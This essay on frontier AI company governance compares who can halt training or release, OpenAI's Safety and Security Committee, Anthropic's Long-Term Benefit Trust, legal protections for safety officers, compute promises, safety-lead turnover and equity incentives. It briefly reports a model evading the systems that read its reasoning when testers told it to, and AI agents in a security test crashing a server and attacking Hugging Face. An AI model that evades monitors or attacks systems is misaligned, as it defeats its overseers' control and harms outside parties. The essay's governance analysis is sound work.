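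The Naval Reactors director's closest equivalents to training, internal deployment and release are building a reactor, starting it up and taking it to sea. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks.

| Role | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal deployment? | Can it stop release? | Who can overrule it? | Who can remove the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
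| Director of Naval Reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody in line management | The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy, if both agree |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably, if the decision is "relevant" | Probably, if the decision is "relevant" | Probably, if both signatures are needed | Not stated; possibly the chief executive | Not stated; presumably the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it recommends | No, it recommends | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a designee | Presumably the chief executive, who appoints the members |
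| OpenAI's head of preparedness | No | No | No | Senior management | Presumably senior management |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not stated | In some cases | Yes, at dangerous capability levels | Not stated | Presumably senior management |
| Microsoft's responsible executives | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, but they are line management | Presumably the chief executive | Presumably the chief executive |
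| Meta's leadership team | Yes, but it is line management | Not stated | Yes, but it is line management | Presumably the chief executive | Presumably the chief executive |
| xAI's risk owners | No stated power | No stated power | No stated power | Presumably senior management | Presumably senior management |

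## Boards, committees and trusts above management

A board of directors can overrule a release and dismiss the chief executive who ordered it. Boards usually represent investors, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body that is meant to consider more than investors' returns. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Both have considerable power on paper, but OpenAI's board also had such power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and agreed to reinstate him within days.

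### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for the company or invest in it afterwards. This is a particular weakness at an AI company, because much of its value lies in researchers whom a competitor would gladly hire.

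An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis therefore shows what can happen when directors make a decision that staff and investors oppose, but it isn't an example of those groups overriding a safety decision.

Directors who ordered a safety halt might face less pressure. Holding back one model harms employees and investors much less than losing a chief executive they support, and a failed test would give directors a better explanation than this board gave. But a long halt to all frontier training could hurt investors more than a change of chief executive, and would probably bring similar pressure on directors.

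### How the Safety and Security Committee got its powers

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, six months after the crisis (OpenAI, 2025). Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. After a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, the committee became an independent oversight body without him. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explains that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed its concerns.

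The committee gained outside support in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan because the nonprofit is a charity, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

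The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the committee's two main powers. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

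The committee can therefore refuse a model that passes every test, and management can't get one past it just by relaxing a rule.

The approval right could be stronger still, since it might require the company to wait for the committee before acting. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security". The right might cover starting a large training run, or it might cover little more than public releases. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal deployment.

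The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main difference is that OpenAI has now promised a state government that the committee will keep those powers.

The memorandum also describes a rule in the company's charter that directors deciding on safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A director deciding on a 30-day hold would therefore weigh the harm it might prevent against what the public would lose by waiting, without counting the company's lost revenue.

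### What California can enforce

The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The document sets no fines, so the court would have to work out a remedy. The attorney general and OpenAI are the only parties, so if the company ignored the committee and the Foundation's board allowed it, Kolter would probably have to persuade the attorney general to sue.

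The attorney general also needs to find out that something is wrong. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and gives the attorney general no right to refuse the change. For a change of control or of the company's mission, the notice period is 21 days, and the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The Foundation does not have to pay for experts to judge whether a model is safe.

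The memorandum requires senior company managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. It doesn't require the Safety and Security Committee to attend. The attorney general would probably notice if OpenAI abolished that committee, but might never learn that it had stopped asking hard questions.

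### Who sits on the committee

In late 2025 the committee had four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Everyone but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Both states required the chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as its directors, but he owes no duty to the company's shareholders.

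The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a further condition, that within a year at least one more Foundation director would not sit on the company's board. As the deadline approached, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had not named such a director. Two directors who joined in July served on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

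Later in September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a nonprofit research group in the same field. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined both its board and the safety committee, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy the condition. Christiano also advises the US government's AI testing center, which will lose some of his help because he will now recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

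Christiano and Kolter know enough to challenge the company's researchers on technical questions, which NASA's safety staff could rarely do with shuttle engineers. But if the other three members have stayed, directors who sit on both boards still have a majority. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

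Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board and has no interest in getting rich has some reason to want OpenAI to do well, because a higher share price gives the Foundation more money for its charitable work. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and close to $200 billion by September 2026.

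### Whether the committee has blocked anything

The committee has delayed models, but it is not publicly known to have blocked one permanently. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions and requests for more data before its "final review" had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

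This testimony is good evidence that a body above management can slow a release. The mention of a final review also suggests that at least some models wait for the committee, which in practice would be positive approval. But it is unclear which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Management may not have objected because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

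The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a harder case. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking, and the Preparedness Framework still did not specify what safeguards such a model needed. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. A committee with the power to look beyond the thresholds could reasonably have asked for more time. The committee may have done so, since OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Neither announcement mentions the committee, so readers can't tell whether it approved the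 model, demanded changes or had no part in the decision.

It is also unclear whether the committee was behind the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for what seemed to be its own decision, but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. If the committee was behind the cancellation, disclosing that would have been the best available proof of its independence. Confidentiality may help managers speak frankly to the committee, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the committee works.

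### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is a step further from release decisions, because its main power is to choose directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but doesn't by itself hold them accountable for doing so. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability.

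*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design. Five trustees manage the Trust to serve a purpose, rather than to benefit particular people as in most trusts. They would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust can now appoint and remove four of seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

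Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its stock market listing, divides the votes among five classes of shares.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including electing the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
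| Class A | Ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders on general matters, but they can't elect the Trust's four directors. Those four hold a one-seat majority on the board, so if the other three directors side with management, the Trust's directors can stop a release only if all four agree.

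The Trust loses its majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the Trust had three directors on the board and one vacancy, which left the two sides equal. Under the charter in force before the company's listing, the chief executive broke ties. If the Trust was slow to fill a seat, it could therefore give the deciding vote to the chief executive, whom it was supposed to check.

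The three directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When the Trust appointed Narasimhan, Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He therefore has experience of needing an outsider's permission. None of the three made a career in AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, though Anthropic's filing includes AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise.

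Anthropic's directors also have weaker instructions than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets them put safety first, but it also gives a director who prefers to release a model a respectable legal reason to do so.

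A Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from competitors' models needs the Trust's approval. In all other cases, the Trust has to work through the board. Trustees who opposed a release would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them and hope the new majority would overrule the chief executive. They could not do this quickly, and the model might already be in public use by the time they finished.

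### Who could remove the Trust

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the older criticism that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on terms Anthropic has not made public. The charter offers no easy way to do this. The version in force before the listing required large majorities of several share classes, and the Trust's own consent, to turn the Trust's special share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that the means of removing the Trust must be in its private trust agreement, and presumed that a large majority of shareholders could use it.

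Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people it is supposed to check. The chief executive is one of the founders, and the employees work for him. At OpenAI, a revolt by employees helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's staff might defend the Trust if they thought it was right about a danger, and the founders' need for staff support makes it harder for them to act alone. But many employees own shares, and trustees who wanted to stop a popular model could not count on their support. The Naval Reactors director's staff and contractors have no vote on whether the office continues to exist.

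### What part-time directors can and cannot do

A committee that meets periodically is poorly suited to making urgent decisions. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this timeline, could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

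A full-time officer could have ruled on the test the day staff raised the alarm. The officer might have let it continue, but would have had to make that decision, and would have been there when the server crashed a week later. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack. That work suits a part-time body much better, because the committee can take its time, call for documents and question the people involved.

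Directors also join the process late. By the final review, the company has chosen the tests, settled the exceptions and spent the money, so a refusal is expensive. An officer who approves the test plan and the start of training can fix a problem earlier, when fixing it costs less.

Part-time directors also depend on other people's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, and the evidence behind it is presumably far longer. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the safety committee has its own staff to read this material. The committee could probably get help, because the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. NASA's warrant holders never had such a right. But the staff would still be company employees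 unless the Foundation hired its own.

The Foundation may not see this as its job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the Foundation's oversight of the company.

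Directors have a clear advantage over a safety officer because the chief executive can't fire them. They also have other careers, so losing a board seat would not cost them their livelihood. Since they don't approve every test and exception, they can judge an officer's decisions without defending their own. Above all, a majority of directors can replace the chief executive, which no safety officer could do.

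A company could have both an officer who makes the daily decisions and a committee that hears appeals and protects the officer. The officer would also give the committee information that hasn't passed through management. OpenAI's committee already has most of the legal power this would require, but it would need technical staff and a right to be told promptly about serious incidents. At Anthropic, the board would have to hear the appeals, because the Trust has no general power to halt a release.

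## Appointment, removal, reporting lines and staff

A board committee can protect a safety officer only if it has a say in whether the officer keeps the job. No frontier AI company is known to give its safety lead a fixed term of several years or protection from dismissal. Banks and companies subject to European privacy law have more experience employing people to tell managers things they don't want to hear.

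### Who appoints the officer

A chief executive who appoints and dismisses the officer controls the career of the person who is meant to refuse their requests when necessary. It is better for the full board to appoint the officer, though the chief executive often sits on the board and gives it much of its information about the officer's work. A committee without executives, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is more independent of the chief executive. An outside body is the most independent, but it knows the candidates least and may pick someone the researchers don't respect.

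The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, says the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer. The standard, summarized in BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, also calls for the officer to have enough stature, resources and access to the board. The full principles, from 2015, add that the officer should not run any business that earns revenue or hold another senior management post. Jared Kaplan, who has been both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, would probably not meet the requirement against holding a second post.

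The principles have gaps. They bind a bank only as far as its national supervisor applies them, and a board that merely approves appointments may see only agreeable candidates. They also can't guarantee that a bank has a chief risk officer. Silicon Valley Bank went without a permanent one for about eight months of 2022 and failed the following March, though it had other serious problems.

An AI company's chief executive could propose a candidate, subject to the committee's approval. Removal could require the consent of both the committee and an outside body, much as the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy must agree to remove the director of Naval Reactors. A deputy already approved by the committee would fill any vacancy, so that the chief executive could not install an acting officer and prolong the search.

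### Fixed terms and removal for cause

Most American employees work at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. A fixed term helps a safety officer only if the company can't end it early. An officer who wants a second term also has a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, a problem that a single long term avoids.

OpenAI, by contrast, rotated the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives", a spokesperson said in April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Rotation may keep a chair from growing too close to the research teams. But at one major model every 110 days, a one-year chair would judge about three models and then go back to working for the people who had wanted to ship them. A four-year term would cover about 13. An eight-year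 term may be too long because technical knowledge in the field dates so quickly.

Removal for cause means that the company can remove the officer only for a reason on an agreed list, such as misconduct, incapacity or neglect of the job. The list has to exclude disagreement with the officer's decisions. The same restriction should apply to suspension, since an officer on indefinite leave can't refuse approval.

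### How European law protects data protection officers

Many organizations in the EU must have a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors whether they obey it. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids them to instruct the officer on how to do this work, or to dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organization must provide the necessary resources and access to data.

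The weak point is the phrase "for doing it", because an employer can nearly always give another reason. German law therefore requires just cause for any dismissal. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* describes how the company Leistritz dismissed its officer with ordinary notice because it was outsourcing the work as part of a reorganization. The German courts did not accept this as just cause. The CJEU (2022), the EU's highest court, ruled that a country may protect officers this strongly. But the law firm Wiggin explains that the protection can't force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or no longer does the job properly.

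A second case concerned conflicts of interest. X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker, removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The CJEU again accepted the German rule, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*. The court also held that a conflict can arise if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organization processes personal data (CJEU, 2023). Germany's Federal Labor Court later upheld the removal.

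By the same logic, an AI safety officer should not also decide how to train models. But under this rule, a company could give an officer a second job and then cite the conflict as cause for dismissal. A charter that banned second jobs from the start would prevent this.

The German rule would have helped against a reorganization, which is how OpenAI has ended several safety teams. But data protection officers only advise and monitor. An AI company would have much more reason to get rid of an officer who can delay a model worth billions of dollars, so the rule might not protect that officer as well.

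### What Delaware law allows

The United States has no equivalent of Article 38 for AI safety officers, although some laws protect whistleblowers. A company would have to build the protection into its own legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do this under Delaware corporate law.

Section 141(a) of that law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. The board can generally remove officers with or without cause. If it promised never to dismiss the safety officer, it would give up part of its power to manage the company, and a stockholder might ask a court to strike the promise down.

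A lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company tested how much power a board can give up by contract. When the bank went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, kept 96.8% of the votes. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) reports that a separate agreement also barred the board from taking major actions without Ken Moelis's approval. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023.

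In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were void because a company could restrict its board this way only through its charter, not through an ordinary contract. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements with founders and investors.

The state legislature responded that summer by adding section 122(18). A corporation can now promise current or future stockholders that it will not take a given action without somebody's consent, even if its charter doesn't mention the arrangement. The contract can't contain anything that would be illegal in a charter, and directors still owe the corporation their legal duties.

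The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on January 20, 2026, on narrower grounds. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that an arrangement is void only if the company had no lawful way of achieving it. The founder's rights were therefore at most voidable, so they stood unless someone challenged them in time. The pension fund had waited nearly nine years, and the court applied a three-year limit. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out, or address the substance of the 2024 amendment.

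For a safety officer, the amendment matters more than the appeal. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both hold shares, so either could sign an agreement that the company will not dismiss the officer or reduce the officer's powers without that shareholder's consent. An officer could sign such an agreement personally only by holding stock, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the officer's income should not depend on the company's success.

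A charter provision would be stronger, since a removal that violated it would be invalid, not just a breach of contract. But a board and a majority of stockholders can usually amend a charter. The holder of a special class of shares can block such an amendment if any change to the class's rights requires the holder's consent. Anthropic already has such a class for the Trust, though the shares carry votes on directors, not officers.

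| Instrument | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract with the officer | Make the company pay for dismissing the officer without cause | Keep the officer in the job, since courts rarely order this |
| Agreement with an outside stockholder | Require the stockholder's consent to a removal | Bind the company once both sides agree to change it |
| Charter provision | Make an unauthorized removal invalid | Prevent a later amendment |
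| Special share class | Give an outside body a veto over removal and over changes to the rule | Make that body use its veto |

The best protection would combine the last two. It would still depend on someone being willing to sue and on the special class surviving, and Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust. Legal instruments of this kind also do little good if the officer keeps the title while management gives the work to somebody else.

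### Reporting lines and access to results

OpenAI moved its safety work further into its research organization in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. Chen's reason was that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*).

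That is a serious reason, since safety staff who sit with researchers hear about problems sooner. But the head of safety systems now works under a research executive, so a warning to the chief executive may have to pass through someone with a stake in the model.

The same applies to information about who is doing what. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team that month, but Constantin notes that it had not previously said which executive the team's specialists in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement report to. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

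An officer needs to be able to bypass these layers, with the right to address the board committee without an executive in the room and to see raw test results before anyone summarizes them. The officer's staff should also be able to run their own tests on a model during training. They need computing power for this, which is often the scarcest resource at an AI company.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing

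Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that it never got close to that amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its allocation came out of a general budget that management reassessed every quarter, and management routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike had made a similar complaint in public. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according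 to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. Because the promise referred to the computing OpenAI had in 2023, even 20% a year would have become a smaller share as the company's total grew. If the total was 100 units in the first year and doubled annually, to 800 in the fourth, a team with 20 units a year would end up with 2.5% of it, and one with 5 units a year would have about 0.6%.

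Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the trouble had existed from the start. Either way, the team's resources depended on goodwill. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 less than a year after announcing it and reassigned its members.

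Superalignment did research and had no role in approving models, so an officer who only reviews models would need far less than 20%. The officer's entitlement should still be a share of the company's current computing rather than a past total, and the officer's staff should be able to check the figure. The board committee would approve the budget for several years at a time. Tests that the officer orders before a decision would take priority over other work, and if management didn't supply the chips, the decision on the model would be delayed until it did.

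### Turnover of safety leads since 2024

At least twelve people who led safety or ethics work at OpenAI left their posts between May 2024 and August 2026, about one every ten weeks. The list below draws on Obsolete, Stan, Gizmodo and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

| Date | Leader | Area | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superalignment | Both left the company |
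| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Preparedness | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Alignment | Left for Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Readiness for advanced AI | Left, and OpenAI disbanded his team |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Safety systems | Left the company |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Preparedness | Became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
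| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Safety research on mental health | Left the company |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Mission alignment | OpenAI disbanded the team; he became chief futurist and left in July |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Safety systems | Left after two years in the post |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Had led safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group | Left the company |
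| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Ethics | Left after less than a year |

The number of safety staff below them also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had dropped that year from about 30 to 16.

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Officer once in the same period, as far as is publicly known, and Kaplan's predecessor stayed on as chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic looks better than it should in this comparison because one post is being compared with many. OpenAI's head of safety systems has changed twice, which is unremarkable for a fast-growing technology company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI divide the responsibility among councils and executives, so they have no single post to count.

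High turnover doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes caution. Several people went to competitors, and OpenAI was losing senior staff in other departments too. One person familiar with the 2026 departures told Axios they were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that Heidecke left because the company wanted faster releases.

Protection from removal would have made little difference in most of these cases, because most of the leaders resigned. The clearest exception is Mądry, whom a former senior employee described to Obsolete as the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Rules on removal might also have stopped OpenAI from closing Brundage's and Achiam's teams, and so kept their posts open for successors. Resources and access matter more than a guaranteed term for people who resign because they can't get computing power or a hearing.

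Public notice would help with both kinds of departure. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's reassignment or Candela's, and Candela's became known about three weeks later through his LinkedIn post. Under the Basel principles, a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Listed American companies must report the departure of their chief executive, finance chief and a few other top executives within four business days, but this rule would usually not cover a safety officer.

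US securities rules are stricter when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, and require the company to describe the disagreement. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its safety officer and extend it to any cut management makes to the officer's powers, staff or computing. The officer should be able to publish a reply, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Otherwise, the company could describe any forced exit as voluntary.

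## Pay, shares and future jobs

A safety officer whom the chief executive can't dismiss may still lose money by refusing to approve a model. Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an officer's wealth usually depends on the models they judge. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company listed on November 19, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

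### What a refusal could cost the officer

Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in installments over about four years. An employee who leaves early loses the unvested shares. After a stock market listing, employees may also have to wait before selling vested shares, a restriction known as a lock-up.

Suppose Anthropic's safety officer owns 200,000 vested shares. The price closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so the holding would have been worth about $17.8 million. If refusing to approve a model lowered the price by 5%, the officer would lose about $889,000.

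Unvested shares could matter even more. If the officer had another 100,000 shares still to vest, dismissal would cost them $8.9 million. A refusal that raised the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points would have an expected cost of $889,000, the same as the loss from the fall in the share price.

The 5% is an assumption, and a refusal might not lower the price at all. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training. But the delay may not explain the rise. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also called for the whole industry to slow down, which would cost Anthropic less than delaying alone. Investors might react worse to suddenly losing a finished model they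 were counting on.

Anthropic's shares have also moved by more than 5% for other reasons. They fell 6% in early trading the day after the listing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). They gained almost 11% on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). That gain would have made the officer about $1.8 million richer in a day. These swings don't remove the bias, because the officer can't control them but can choose whether to refuse a model.

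Lock-ups affect when a refusal would cost a safety officer the most money. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. More shares become available for sale on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2. An officer who planned to sell on January 5 would have a reason to put off bad news until January 6.

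The officer also couldn't legally sell just before announcing a refusal, since that would be insider trading. Executives often avoid this problem by scheduling their sales months ahead, but the officer would still want a high share price on the scheduled dates.

### When shares encourage caution

A reasonable argument for paying the officer in shares is that a disaster could ruin the company, so an officer who has to keep the shares for years has a financial reason to prevent one.

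In the example, suppose that refusing the model cuts by one percentage point the risk of a disaster that would make the shares worthless. On average, this saves the officer 1% of $17.8 million, or $178,000, but the refusal also lowers the share price, which costs the officer $889,000. The officer comes out ahead financially only if the refusal cuts the risk by more than five percentage points. Doubling the officer's shares doubles both amounts, so a larger holding would not make the officer more careful.

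Long holding periods help because they give the share price time to recover from a refusal before the officer can sell. If it does recover, the refusal costs the officer nothing, and even a small reduction in risk makes it worthwhile.

Shares help much less if the harm appears after the officer has sold them, or if nobody can trace it to the company. In a great disaster, the officer, like the company, would still bear only a small part of the harm, because shares can't lose more than their whole value.

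Executives who own shares in their company can avoid some of the losses those shares are supposed to make them fear, because they can sell before a disaster. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) found that between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers through bonuses and share sales. They lost a great deal on the shares they kept when the banks collapsed in 2008, but they didn't lose most of their wealth, as many people had assumed when they concluded that the executives' pay couldn't have encouraged reckless risks. The payouts don't prove that pay caused the collapses, but they show that executives can own shares when a company fails without having had all their money at stake.

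### Evidence from banks, auditors and company lawyers

Paying people for approvals makes them approve more. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* examines a large bank that switched some of its loan officers from a salary to pay that rose with their lending volume. They approved more loans, and more of their borrowers defaulted. This finding would apply fairly directly to a bonus for each model released, but no AI company is known to pay its safety lead such a bonus. Shares are a weaker incentive, because any one approval is only part of what moves the share price.

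Research on bank risk officers is closer to the AI case, but it mostly measures the officers' standing. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. It scored each bank on six measures, such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. It measured risk by how far the bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year. The average fall was 4.7%.

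On those days, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had losses 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. With a 13.2% reduction, the average fall would have been about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that a bank may become more cautious and strengthen its risk department at the same time, but their further tests suggest that this doesn't fully explain the smaller losses.

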